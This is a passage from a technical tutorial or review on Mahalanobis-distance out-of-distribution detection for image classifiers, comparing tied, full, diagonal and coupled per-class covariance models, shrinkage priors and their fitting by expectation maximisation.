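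Ignoring these directions does not always harm far-OOD detection. In the CIFAR-10 results of Linderman and colleagues, RMDS beats MDS on SVHN by 92.25 to 90.19, even though Kamoi and Kobayashi found the cancelled directions so useful on the same pair of datasets. House numbers apparently also look unusual in the nine directions that separate the classes. A user who expects new classes similar to the known ones has good reason to prefer RMDS, or the tied model with $B = \hat B$. If broken sensors or unrelated images are also likely, it is safer to monitor $\mathrm{MD}_0$ separately, because neither RMDS nor the tied model's score responds to a deviation confined to the cancelled directions.

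## A separate covariance for each class: full, diagonal and coupled

The tied model and RMDS both assume that all classes have the same covariance. ImageNet features do not fit this assumption well, but about 1,300 images per class is a small sample for estimating a 768 × 768 matrix. As a compromise, the hierarchical models of Linderman and colleagues give each class its own covariance but draw them all from a common prior, which pulls the estimates towards the average.

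### Evidence that class covariances differ

To compare the thousand ImageNet classes in pairs, Linderman and colleagues use the Förstner–Moonen distance between two covariance matrices:

$$d(\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2) = \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{D} (\log \lambda_i)^2\Big]^{1/2},$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$. Each eigenvalue is the ratio of the two classes' variances along one direction. If one class has variances 1 and 1, and another has 2 and 0.5 in the same directions, the distance is 0.98. Equal matrices have distance zero.

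Two covariances estimated from data differ even when the true ones are equal, so the distances between class covariances need a baseline. Linderman and colleagues drew 1,000 matrices from a Wishart distribution, which describes how covariances estimated from Gaussian samples vary. They used the pooled covariance as the true value and the average class size as the number of samples. The distances between the real class covariances were systematically larger than those between the simulated ones.

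To save computation, they kept only 128 of the 768 dimensions. With 128 dimensions and about 1,280 images per class, sampling error alone puts the estimated covariances of two classes a little over 5 apart. Two classes whose true variances differ by 50% in every direction would be 4.6 apart without sampling error.

The baseline assumes Gaussian features. Heavy tails make estimated covariances vary more, which could account for part of the excess. Shuffling the class labels of the centred features and repeating the comparison would give a baseline without this assumption. Still, the variance score of Müller and Hein, which covers all directions, supports the same conclusion. For a DeiT3 transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and related to the network used here, the score is 0.24, so a typical class variance differs from the pooled one by about 49%. The score expected from sampling error is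 0.002, and even ten times that would be far too small to explain the observed score.

Linderman and colleagues plotted the variances of five randomly chosen classes across all dimensions and found that each class tended to be above the average in almost every dimension or below it in almost every dimension. Over all classes, the deviations from the average were strongly positively correlated between dimensions, except for the first few dimensions, which separate the classes best.

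Feature length is a likely cause, since it varies strongly between classes on some networks. If one class's vectors are 20% longer than another's but otherwise alike, all its variances are 44% higher. Heavy tails could also contribute, because a single image with a very long feature vector raises every estimated variance of its class. But if each vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor, the sampling errors of the variances in two uncorrelated directions have a correlation of at most one third, so stronger correlations must come from real differences between classes.

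### The cost of estimating them separately

A symmetric $D \times D$ matrix has $D(D+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 295,296 for $D = 768$. The tied model uses one such matrix. With a separate matrix for each of a thousand classes, the total is about 295 million entries if the matrices are full and 768,000 if they are diagonal. A class of 1,300 images provides about 3.4 feature values per entry of its own full matrix, compared with about 3,300 per entry when the whole training set is used to estimate the tied matrix.

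The effect of so little data shows up in the distances of new points. Suppose a class is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $N$ training points give the average $\bar{x}$ and the usual unbiased covariance estimate $S$, with divisor $N - 1$. A new point $x$ from the same class differs from $\bar{x}$ because both vary around $\mu$:

$$x - \bar{x} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \tfrac{N+1}{N}\,\Sigma\right).$$

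The matrix $(N-1)S$ has a Wishart distribution with $N - 1$ degrees of freedom. The average of its inverse is a known multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S^{-1}\big] = \frac{N-1}{N-D-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad N > D + 2.$$

For Gaussian data $\bar{x}$ and $S$ are independent, so the two averages multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\bar{x})^\top S^{-1} (x-\bar{x})\big] = \frac{D\,(N+1)(N-1)}{N\,(N-D-2)}.$$

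With the true mean and covariance, the average squared distance of new points from the same class would be $D = 768$. With estimates from $N = 1{,}300$ training points, it is about 1,884, or 2.45 times as much. The training points have an average squared distance of $D(N-1)/N \approx 767$, so their distances do not reveal the problem.

The inflation comes from directions in which the estimated variance is too small. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from 1,300 points in 768 dimensions range from about 0.05 to 3.1. The Mahalanobis distance divides squared deviations by these eigenvalues, so it multiplies them by up to 19 in some directions and by only 0.3 in others, although all directions are equally informative.

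The uneven weights change the ranking of inputs because they add noise. Inflation alone would not change it if it affected ID and OOD inputs equally. Suppose OOD inputs have the same covariance as a class but a different mean. When $N$ and $D$ are both large, estimation error multiplies the gap between the two groups' average squared distances by $1/(1 - D/N)$, but it multiplies their standard deviation by $1/(1-D/N)^{3/2}$. Measured in standard deviations, the gap therefore shrinks to $\sqrt{1 - D/N}$ of its original size, which is 0.64 for an ImageNet class.

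Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated the problem by drawing training and test points from one Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions, close to the 2,048 features of a ResNet-101. With 5,000 training points, they concluded that a detector with per-class covariances could recognise only OOD inputs more than 62 units from the class. With 20,000, the limit fell to 50. The formula above gives typical held-out distances of 57.8 and 47.1 for these two training sizes, against 44.7 for a perfectly known covariance, so the limits lie just above the range of ordinary test points.

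Their next simulation shifted the OOD mean by 8 standard deviations. The separation between OOD and test distances rose from 39 to 154 as the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 points. Most of this rise is an artefact of the measure, a $t$ statistic that grows with the square root of the number of test points, because the test set grew along with the training set. Dividing out that growth leaves an improvement of about 25%, in line with the factor $\sqrt{1 - D/N}$. The same approximation gives an AUROC of about 76% with the true covariance and 71% with one estimated from 5,000 points. Estimation error lowers the AUROC here, but most of the difficulty comes from the 2,000 dimensions, nearly all of which contain only noise.

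On real features, Maciejewski and colleagues found that no model was consistently best. The next table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100.

| ID → OOD | One covariance per class | Shared covariance | Diagonal per class | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 89.33 | 91.13 | 86.59 | 93.00 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 85.91 | 78.18 | 86.30 | 87.38 |
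| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 81.31 | 81.82 | 85.85 | 75.21 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 69.42 | 65.65 | 69.77 | 73.29 |

Separate full covariances did better than the shared one on both near-OOD pairs, even though a CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images for 1,664 features, too few for its sample covariance matrix to be invertible. Separate diagonal covariances, which ignore correlations between features, did slightly better than full ones. Euclidean distance, which ignores covariance, did best in three of the four comparisons but was clearly the worst in the fourth, so it is not a safe choice either.

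### Per-class Gaussians without sharing

The best-known detector with a separate covariance for each class is DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021). After training the network, DDU computes the mean and covariance of each class and scores an input by the density of the resulting mixture. It uses neither a prior nor a background density. The method is still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes it.

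DDU needs a network whose features keep different images apart. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Together these encourage the network to keep distances between features roughly proportional to distances between inputs.

With a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, DDU reached an AUROC of 97.86% on SVHN and 91.34% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.44% and 89.39% for the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The OOD set for ImageNet was ImageNet-O, a collection of images from other classes that classifiers tend to label confidently. DDU was weak there, scoring 59.44% with a ResNet-50 and 63.15% with a wider ResNet, but it still beat softmax entropy, which stayed near 50%.

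We cannot use these figures to separate the effect of unshared covariances from that of a very hard OOD set. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 images, so the estimated covariance of each class has zero variance in at least 749 directions. This matrix cannot be inverted without some correction, and the score then depends heavily on that correction.

### The full model and its shrinkage

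The full model of Linderman and colleagues has a complete covariance matrix for every class, with a normal-inverse-Wishart prior:

$$\Sigma_k \sim \mathrm{IW}\big(\nu_0,\; (\nu_0 - D - 1)\,\hat\Sigma\big), \qquad \mu_k \mid \Sigma_k \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_0,\; \Sigma_k/\kappa_0\big).$$

The inverse Wishart (IW) is a distribution over covariance matrices. With this parameterization, its mean is the pooled covariance $\hat\Sigma$ for any $\nu_0 > D + 1$. A larger $\nu_0$ keeps the class covariances closer to $\hat\Sigma$, and a larger $\kappa_0$ keeps the class means closer to the overall mean $\mu_0$.

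This prior is conjugate, which means that the posterior has the same form and needs no numerical integration. Apart from a small term that depends on the distance between the class average and $\mu_0$, the posterior mean of a class covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_k \mid \mathcal{D}_k] \approx w_k\,\hat\Sigma + (1 - w_k)\,\hat\Sigma_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\nu_0 - D - 1}{\nu_0 + N_k - D - 1},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the class's own training points. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves each estimate towards a common value. Take $\nu_0 = 1{,}300$, close to the average class size, which Linderman and colleagues recommend as a starting point for fitting. For a class with 1,300 images, the weight on the shared matrix is 531/1,831, or about 0.29. For a class with only 130 images, it is 0.80.

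Even a weight of 0.29 helps a lot. If the classes had the same covariance, the average squared distance of a held-out point would fall from 2.45 to about 1.34 times its nominal value. The detector would keep about 88% of the separation that the true covariance gives, instead of 64%. Small eigenvalues benefit most, because adding a fraction of the shared matrix stops them from getting close to zero.

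As the prior strength $\nu_0$ grows without limit, $w_k$ approaches 1 and all classes get the pooled covariance. As $\nu_0$ falls towards $D + 1$, $w_k$ approaches zero and each class's covariance is estimated from its own data, as in DDU. Expectation maximisation estimates $\nu_0$ and $\kappa_0$ from the training data.

Both predictive densities are multivariate Student's $t$ distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian because they average over uncertainty about the covariance. The prior predictive density for an unseen class has $\nu_0 - D + 1$ degrees of freedom, which is 533 when $\nu_0 = 1{,}300$. The posterior predictive density of a class with 1,300 images then has 1,833 degrees of freedom.

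At the upper limit of $\nu_0$, the full model has a tied covariance but still differs from RMDS in its assumption about class means. It gives them a prior covariance of $\Sigma_k/\kappa_0$, so they vary most in the directions where the variance within classes is largest. In whitened features, however, the class means differ most where the variance within classes is smallest. In the earlier two-feature example, the within-class variances are 0.2 and 1, and the variances of the class means are 0.8 and 0. The best single value of $\kappa_0$ is about 0.5, which gives the class means prior variances of 0.4 and 2. The full model therefore gives the mean of a new class the most prior variance in the second feature, where the means of the known classes do not differ.

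### Earlier uses of shrinkage

Jerome Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis (1989) is the classical forerunner of the full model. Linear discriminant analysis uses one covariance for all classes, and quadratic discriminant analysis uses one per class. Friedman's method moves between the two with a parameter that blends each class covariance with the pooled one. A second parameter blends the result with a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises the smallest eigenvalues and lowers the largest. Friedman chose both parameters by cross-validation to minimise classification errors on held-out data. The hierarchical model instead sets the strength of pooling by how probable it makes the training features, and it automatically gives small classes a larger share of the pooled matrix.

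Shrinkage also helps a detector with only one covariance if it has little data. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested this on the task of detecting unknown kinds of request in messages to software assistants. With five examples of each known kind, shrinkage estimators beat the plain covariance on every dataset. With ten examples of each of 150 kinds, the plain covariance was already competitive. Its 768 × 768 matrix came from 1,500 samples, a ratio of samples to dimensions close to that of a single ImageNet class. Estimation error at this ratio evidently does not always spoil detection, although text features may behave differently from image features.

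### Diagonal and coupled diagonal models

The diagonal model keeps only the variances of each class. Every dimension $d$ has its own prior:

$$\sigma_{k,d}^2 \sim \chi^{-2}\big(\nu_{0,d},\, \sigma_{0,d}^2\big), \qquad \mu_{k,d} \mid \sigma_{k,d}^2 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{0,d},\, \sigma_{k,d}^2/\kappa_{0,d}\big).$$

Here $\chi^{-2}$ denotes the scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, the one-dimensional counterpart of the inverse Wishart. A variance drawn from it equals $\nu_{0,d}\,\sigma_{0,d}^2$ divided by a chi-squared random number with $\nu_{0,d}$ degrees of freedom. The posterior again blends the class's own variance with the shared one, which has a weight of about $\nu_{0,d}/(\nu_{0,d} + N_k)$.

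Variances alone are easy to estimate. With 1,300 Gaussian points, the relative error of a variance estimate is about 4%. Applying the held-out formula to each of the 768 dimensions separately and summing gives an average squared distance of about 770, almost exactly the nominal 768.

The model also has a separate $\nu_{0,d}$ and $\kappa_{0,d}$ for each dimension, so classes can have similar variances in one dimension and very different ones in another. Separate values of $\kappa_{0,d}$ also remove the full model's problem with class means. In the two-feature example, $\kappa_{0,1} = 0.25$ gives the means a variance of 0.8 along the first direction, and a very large $\kappa_{0,2}$ gives them almost no variance along the second.

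However, a diagonal model ignores the correlations that remain within each class after whitening and rotation. In the earlier example of two features with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the full covariance gives the points $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ squared distances of 4.2 and 20, while a diagonal model gives them 8 and 2, which reverses their order.

The diagonal prior also treats the variances of a class as unrelated, although in the real data they tend to be high or low together. The coupled diagonal model adds a class scale factor $\gamma_k$ to account for this:

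$$\gamma_k \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha_0, \alpha_0), \qquad \sigma_{k,d}^2 \mid \gamma_k \sim \chi^{-2}\big(\nu_{0,d},\, \gamma_k\, \sigma_{0,d}^2\big).$$

The prior on the means is unchanged. The scale factor $\gamma_k$ has mean 1 and variance $1/\alpha_0$, so when $\alpha_0 = 4$, a class's overall variance typically differs from the average by 50%. Linderman and colleagues give $\gamma_k$ a chi-squared distribution in their main text and a gamma distribution in the fitting procedure. Only the gamma version has the mean of 1 that they state, because the mean of an ordinary chi-squared variable equals its degrees of freedom.

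Coupling makes the biggest difference for an unseen class. Without it, a new class can have a high variance in one dimension and a low one in another, but these differences nearly cancel over 768 dimensions, so the model gives every new class about the same overall spread. Suppose an input's squared deviations from the overall mean are 1.5 times as large as expected, averaged over all dimensions. Its log density is about 36 higher under a Gaussian with all variances multiplied by 1.5 than under one with average variances. The scale factor of a new class is unknown, but with $\alpha_0 = 4$, averaging over it reduces this gain by only 2 or 3. The coupled model therefore gives this input a much higher density under a new class than the diagonal model does. It also does so when the deviations are unusually small. If the squared deviations average 0.7 times their expected size, the gain before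 averaging over the scale factor is about 22.

For each value of the scale factor $\gamma_k$, the coupled model is an ordinary diagonal model with closed-form densities. The posterior of $\gamma_k$ has no closed form, so Linderman and colleagues evaluate the densities on a fine grid of $\gamma_k$ values and take a weighted sum.

The models compare as follows for 1,000 classes and 768 features.

| Model | Covariance parameters | Prior strengths |
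|---|---|---|
| Tied | 295,296 | none for the covariance |
| Full | 295,296,000 | one $\nu_0$ and one $\kappa_0$ |
| Diagonal | 768,000 | $\nu_{0,d}$ and $\kappa_{0,d}$ for each dimension |
| Coupled diagonal | 769,000 | as for the diagonal model, plus $\alpha_0$ |

*Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) takes the idea of a class scale further by giving each class a single variance for all dimensions and no other covariance structure. Raw features would rarely fit such a simple model, so the method trains the network to produce features that do. The coupled model uses an existing network, so it has to fit whatever variances that network's features have.

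### Simulated data

Linderman and colleagues first tested the hierarchical models on data simulated from the full model, with ten classes in two dimensions. They drew the OOD points from the prior predictive density, as if each came from a new class.

In one experiment, each class had 20 training points and the prior strength $\nu_0$ varied. At low $\nu_0$, where the class covariances differ widely, all the hierarchical models clearly outperformed RMDS, the full model by the most. This advantage shrank as $\nu_0$ grew and the class covariances became more alike. The tied model performed like RMDS at every value of $\nu_0$.

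The other experiment fixed $\nu_0$ at 4 and varied the number of training points per class. It included a version of RMDS that measures the distance to each class with that class's own covariance. This "independent RMDS" did well only when every class had plenty of data. The hierarchical models were much better with few points per class, and the gap narrowed as the number of points grew.

Shrinkage may explain less of this lead than it seems to. With $\nu_0 = 4$, two dimensions and 20 points, the weight on the shared covariance is only 1/21, or about 5%. Unlike the hierarchical models, independent RMDS also omits the determinant term of the Gaussian density, so a widely spread class gets no penalty for covering a large region, and it treats each estimated mean and covariance as exact. A version with the determinant term but no prior would show how much the sharing contributes.

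The simulation is also a best case, because the training data and the OOD points follow the full model's assumptions exactly and the features have only two dimensions. With 20 points per class, the held-out distance is 1.25 times its nominal value, compared with 2.45 times for an ImageNet class. The experiments show that separate covariances help when classes differ and the prior describes the differences correctly, but neither condition guarantees success with deep features.

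### Why the full model stops improving on ImageNet

On ImageNet the full model did much worse than the others, so Linderman and colleagues varied the number of dimensions to find out why. They projected the 768 features onto their leading principal components and rotated the projections to align with the eigenvectors of the average within-class covariance. The full model's OOD detection stopped improving at about 128 dimensions. The two diagonal models did considerably better, especially on near OOD, where the diagonal model beat the tied one at every number of dimensions. Classification accuracy levelled off at around 256 dimensions.

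They suspect two causes. One is that the number of parameters grows with the square of the dimension. The formulas above indicate how much harm estimation error could do at each stage of this experiment. The next table assumes 1,300 Gaussian points per class and no shrinkage.

| Dimensions | Full covariance parameters | Held-out squared distance, relative to nominal | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
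| 64 | 2.1 million | 1.05 | 98% |
| 128 | 8.3 million | 1.11 | 95% |
| 256 | 32.9 million | 1.25 | 90% |
| 512 | 131.3 million | 1.65 | 78% |
| 768 | 295.3 million | 2.45 | 64% |

At 768 dimensions, the loss is large enough to explain a good part of the full model's deficit. At 128 dimensions, where progress stops, the loss is only 5%, and shrinkage would reduce it further. The CIFAR-100 results do not fit this explanation well either. Each class has 500 images for 512 features, a worse ratio than on ImageNet, but the full model trails RMDS by only one point of near-OOD AUROC, compared with more than nine on ImageNet.

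The other suspected cause is that the prior has a single strength for the whole matrix. Under the inverse Wishart prior, the variance of a class along any one direction has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(\nu_0 - D - 3)}$. With $D = 768$ and $\nu_0 = 1{,}300$, this is 6%, while the variances of real classes may differ by about 50%. To allow 50%, $\nu_0$ would have to fall to 779. The weight on the shared matrix would then be below 1% for a class with 1,300 images, and the model would lose nearly all the benefit of shrinkage.

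The prior cannot represent the observed pattern of differences either. Under the prior, the correlation between a class's variances in two uncorrelated directions is $1/(\nu_0 - D)$, or 0.002 for $\nu_0 = 1{,}300$ and 0.09 for $\nu_0 = 779$, but in the data these correlations are strongly positive. A model with a scale factor for each class could represent a class that is 50% more spread out but has the usual shape by changing only that one number. The full model can let classes differ more in size only by also letting them differ more in shape. Fitting a full model with the coupled model's scale factor would test this explanation, but Linderman and colleagues did not try this.

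The single $\kappa_0$ may also worsen the full model's OOD detection, since it gives the model a poor description of where a new class might lie. It cannot explain why classification accuracy falls from 80.4% for the tied model to 76.8% for the full one, because with over a thousand images per class the prior on the means hardly affects the choice between known classes. The diagonal models lose about as much accuracy but still detect near-OOD inputs better than the tied model, so accuracy does not reliably indicate which covariance structure detects OOD inputs best.

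### Low-rank covariances and other remedies

As a remedy, Linderman and colleagues suggest a covariance that is the sum of a diagonal matrix and one of low rank:

$$\Sigma_k = \mathrm{diag}(v_{k,1}, \dots, v_{k,D}) + L_k L_k^\top,$$

where $L_k$ has $D$ rows and only $r$ columns. The diagonal part describes variation in each feature separately, and the columns of $L_k$ describe the $r$ most important ways in which features vary together. With $r = 0$ this is the diagonal model, and a large enough $r$ allows any covariance. For $r = 10$ and 768 features, a class needs 8,403 parameters, about 35 times fewer than a full matrix.

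This structure would reduce the number of parameters, and its diagonal part would keep the smallest eigenvalues away from zero. It would not by itself solve the problem with the prior, because each class's $L_k$ would still need some form of sharing, and a class with a larger overall spread would still need a scale factor. One would also have to choose $r$ without using OOD data. The proposal is untested for these mixtures.

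A cruder option is to discard the directions with the least variance. *ReMaD* (2026) does this with a single Mahalanobis distance, because the full distance magnifies noise in directions with small eigenvalues. For features with heavy tails, it lowers the cutoff threshold to 95%. Discarding these directions also removes those in which a per-class covariance is least reliable, but it can remove useful information. Janiak and colleagues found that some networks reach nearly their best detection with a few leading directions, while others need most of the directions.

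The simplest change to the tied model would be to set $\Sigma_k = \gamma_k \hat\Sigma$. This keeps the well-estimated shape of the pooled covariance and adds only one parameter per class, which describes the most visible difference between the classes, their overall scale. In whitened and rotated features, where $\hat\Sigma$ is diagonal, this model is the limit of the coupled diagonal model as every $\nu_{0,d}$ goes to infinity. Comparing the two models would show whether a class needs its own variance in every direction or mainly its own scale.

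## Fitting the model to labelled classes by expectation maximisation

The hierarchical models have two prior strengths, $\nu_0$ for the class covariances and $\kappa_0$ for the class means. Linderman and colleagues estimate both from the training features with expectation maximisation (EM). Because every training point has a label, the unknowns are the mean and covariance of each class, rather than the component assignments that EM is usually used to infer. The expectation step (E-step) averages over these unknowns, and the maximisation step (M-step) chooses the $\nu_0$ and $\kappa_0$ that best fit those averages.

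### What EM maximises

The marginal likelihood is the density of the training features given the prior strengths, after integrating over every class mean and covariance:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \nu_0, \kappa_0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \int \Big[ \prod_{x_n \in \mathcal{D}_k} \mathcal{N}(x_n \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k) \Big]\, p(\mu_k, \Sigma_k \mid \nu_0, \kappa_0)\; d\mu_k\, d\Sigma_k.$$

The marginal likelihood peaks at an intermediate $\nu_0$, because a prior with too large a $\nu_0$ gives almost no probability to class covariances that differ from each other as much as the real ones do, while one with too small a $\nu_0$ spreads its probability over many covariances that no class has.

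Linderman and colleagues fix the centre of the prior before EM starts, setting $\mu_0$ to the mean of all the features and the expected class covariance to the pooled covariance $\hat\Sigma$. This is a form of empirical Bayes, in which the prior's parameters are estimated from the data.

Maximising the marginal likelihood is an established way to choose how far to shrink a covariance matrix. *Core Shrinkage Covariance Estimation for Matrix-variate Data* (2022) also chooses $\nu$ this way and gets the same formula for the weight on the shared matrix. *Shrinkage estimation of large covariance matrices using multiple shrinkage targets* (2018) reports that, for a fixed target, the marginal likelihood is a concave function of this weight, and that the weight that maximises it is often close to the one with the smallest mean squared error. If all classes have the same size, the full model's marginal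 likelihood for a given $\kappa_0$ is a sum of such functions, so it has a single peak in $\nu_0$. For a similar hierarchy, *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Shrinkage Estimation on the Manifold* (2020) instead minimises an unbiased estimate of the squared error.

The closest parallel to the full model comes from genetics. In *Estimating a common covariance matrix for network meta-analysis of gene expression datasets*, Bilgrau, Brøndum and colleagues (2015) gave each of 11 lymphoma studies its own covariance matrix, drawn from a shared inverse Wishart distribution. They estimated the shared matrix by EM rather than fixing it at the pooled covariance. In simulations with three groups, this gave a better estimate than pooling when the groups differed strongly and each had at least as many samples as features. The advantage shrank as the groups became more alike. Fixing the matrix is simpler,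 but it lets a few classes with a very large spread strongly influence the centre of the prior.

### The algorithm for full covariances

The updates use the digamma function $\psi$, which is the derivative of $\log\Gamma$, and its $D$-dimensional version $\psi_D(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \psi\big(a + \tfrac{1-j}{2}\big)$. A prime on either function denotes its derivative.

1. For each class, compute the number of points $N_k$, the average $\bar{x}_k$ and the scatter matrix $S_k = \sum_{x_n \in \mathcal{D}_k} (x_n - \bar{x}_k)(x_n - \bar{x}_k)^\top$. Compute $\mu_0$ and $\hat\Sigma$ from these. The algorithm does not need the individual feature vectors again.

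2. Choose starting values for $\nu_0$ and $\kappa_0$.

3. Update the posterior of each class:

$$\nu_k' = \nu_0 + N_k, \qquad \kappa_k' = \kappa_0 + N_k, \qquad \mu_k' = \frac{\kappa_0 \mu_0 + N_k \bar{x}_k}{\kappa_k'},$$

$$\Psi_k' = (\nu_0 - D - 1)\hat\Sigma + S_k + \frac{\kappa_0 N_k}{\kappa_k'} (\bar{x}_k - \mu_0)(\bar{x}_k - \mu_0)^\top.$$

4. Compute three expectations under that posterior:

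$$\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_k^{-1}] = \nu_k' \Psi_k'^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\log|\Sigma_k|] = \log|\Psi_k'| - \psi_D\!\left(\tfrac{\nu_k'}{2}\right) - D \log 2,$$

$$q_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_k - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (\mu_k - \mu_0)\big] = \frac{D}{\kappa_k'} + \nu_k'\, \delta_k^\top \Psi_k'^{-1} \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \mu_k' - \mu_0.$$

5. Update the strength of the prior on the means: $\kappa_0 \leftarrow KD \,/ \sum_k q_k$.

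6. Update $\nu_0$. The part of the expected log likelihood that depends on it, divided by the number of classes, has the derivatives

$$L' = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[ D \log \tfrac{\nu_0 - D - 1}{2} + \tfrac{D \nu_0}{\nu_0 - D - 1} + \log|\hat\Sigma| - \psi_D\!\left(\tfrac{\nu_0}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{K} \textstyle\sum_k \big( \mathbb{E}[\log|\Sigma_k|] + \mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma\, \mathbb{E}[\Sigma_k^{-1}]) \big) \Big],$$

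$$L'' = \frac{D\,(\nu_0 - 2D - 2)}{2\,(\nu_0 - D - 1)^2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\, \psi_D'\!\left(\tfrac{\nu_0}{2}\right).$$

The new value comes from

$$\frac{1}{\nu_0^{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{\nu_0} + \frac{L'}{\nu_0^2\, L''}.$$

7. Compute the log marginal likelihood at the new values, up to a constant:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ \log Z(\nu_k', \Psi_k', \kappa_k') - \log Z\big(\nu_0, (\nu_0 - D - 1)\hat\Sigma, \kappa_0\big) \Big],$$

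$$\log Z(\nu, \Psi, \kappa) = \log \Gamma_D\!\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\right) + \tfrac{\nu D}{2} \log 2 - \tfrac{\nu}{2} \log|\Psi| - \tfrac{D}{2} \log \kappa,$$

where $\Gamma_D$ is the $D$-dimensional gamma function. Stop if the value has risen by less than a small tolerance since the previous iteration, and otherwise return to step 3.

Linderman and colleagues give no stopping rule. The one in step 7 is the rule that Bilgrau and colleagues use.

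### The expected distance of a class mean

The first term of $q_k$ is $D/\kappa_k'$, but Linderman and colleagues print $1/\kappa_k'$. To derive it, suppose first that $\Sigma_k$ is known. The posterior of the class mean is then $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k', \Sigma_k/\kappa_k')$. Split $\mu_k - \mu_0$ into $(\mu_k - \mu_k') + (\mu_k' - \mu_0)$. The cross terms average to zero, and the first part contributes

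$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_k - \mu_k')^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (\mu_k - \mu_k')\big] = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_k^{-1}\, \frac{\Sigma_k}{\kappa_k'}\right) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(I)}{\kappa_k'} = \frac{D}{\kappa_k'}.$$

Averaging the second part over $\Sigma_k$ gives the remaining term in step 4.

The size of the error depends on how much data each class has. Suppose all classes have $N$ points, and let $r$ be the average squared distance of the class averages from $\mu_0$, measured with $\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_k^{-1}]$ and divided by $D$. If the covariance estimates stay fixed, repeating step 5 with the correct term leads to

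$$\frac{1}{\kappa_0} = r - \frac{1}{N}.$$

Class averages vary partly because the true means differ and partly because each average has sampling error. The correct update subtracts the sampling error once, but in high dimensions the printed term subtracts it roughly twice. With $r = 1$ and 1,300 points per class, this changes $\kappa_0$ by less than 0.1%. With $r = 0.5$ and only 10 points per class, the correct term gives $\kappa_0 = 2.5$ and the printed one gives 3.8. If $r$ is below $4/N$, the printed term makes $\kappa_0$ grow without limit. The error should therefore have had almost no effect on the benchmark results, but it could matter in small-data settings, where the hierarchical prior is most useful.

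### The diagonal model

The diagonal model runs the same algorithm separately in each dimension, with its own $\nu_{0,d}$ and $\kappa_{0,d}$. Scalars replace the matrices, and step 3 becomes

$$\sigma_{k,d}'^2 = \frac{1}{\nu_{0,d} + N_k} \Big[ \nu_{0,d}\, \sigma_{0,d}^2 + S_{k,d} + \frac{\kappa_{0,d} N_k}{\kappa_{0,d} + N_k} (\bar{x}_{k,d} - \mu_{0,d})^2 \Big],$$

where $S_{k,d}$ is the sum of squared deviations from the class average. The expectations are

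$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{k,d}^{-2}] = \frac{1}{\sigma_{k,d}'^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\log \sigma_{k,d}^2] = \log \frac{\nu_{k,d}'\, \sigma_{k,d}'^2}{2} - \psi\!\left(\frac{\nu_{k,d}'}{2}\right), \qquad q_{k,d} = \frac{1}{\kappa_{k,d}'} + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_{k,d}^{-2}]\, (\mu_{k,d}' - \mu_{0,d})^2.$$

Because each dimension has $D = 1$, the first term of $q_{k,d}$ is correct as printed. Dropping the index $d$, the derivatives for $\nu_0$ are

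$$L' = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[ \log \tfrac{\nu_0}{2} + 1 + \log \sigma_0^2 - \psi\!\left(\tfrac{\nu_0}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{K} \textstyle\sum_k \big( \mathbb{E}[\log \sigma_k^2] + \sigma_0^2\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^{-2}] \big) \Big], \qquad L'' = \tfrac{1}{2\nu_0} - \tfrac{1}{4}\, \psi'\!\left(\tfrac{\nu_0}{2}\right).$$

Linderman and colleagues set $\sigma_0^2$ to the pooled variance, but the prior mean of a class variance is $\nu_0 \sigma_0^2/(\nu_0 - 2)$, which is larger. They note that the two are almost equal when $\nu_0$ is large, but at $\nu_0 = 12$ the prior mean for an unseen class is 20% above the pooled variance. Setting $\sigma_0^2$ to $(\nu_0 - 2)/\nu_0$ times the pooled variance would remove the discrepancy for $\nu_0 > 2$, but would also change $L'$ and $L''$. The full model already has a correction of this kind in its factor $\nu_0 - D - 1$.

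Geneticists have long used the same prior for variances. *Efficient differential expression analysis of large-scale single-cell transcriptomics data using Dreamlet* describes how the software package limma estimates the variance of each gene's measurements with a prior fitted across all genes, just as the model here uses a prior fitted across all classes.

### Why ordinary Newton steps fail

The M-step for $\nu_0$ has no closed-form solution. Newton's method would fit a parabola to the objective at the current value and jump to its peak, but this objective is far from parabolic. Minka (2000), in *Beyond Newton’s method*, proposed fitting a curve with a more suitable shape:

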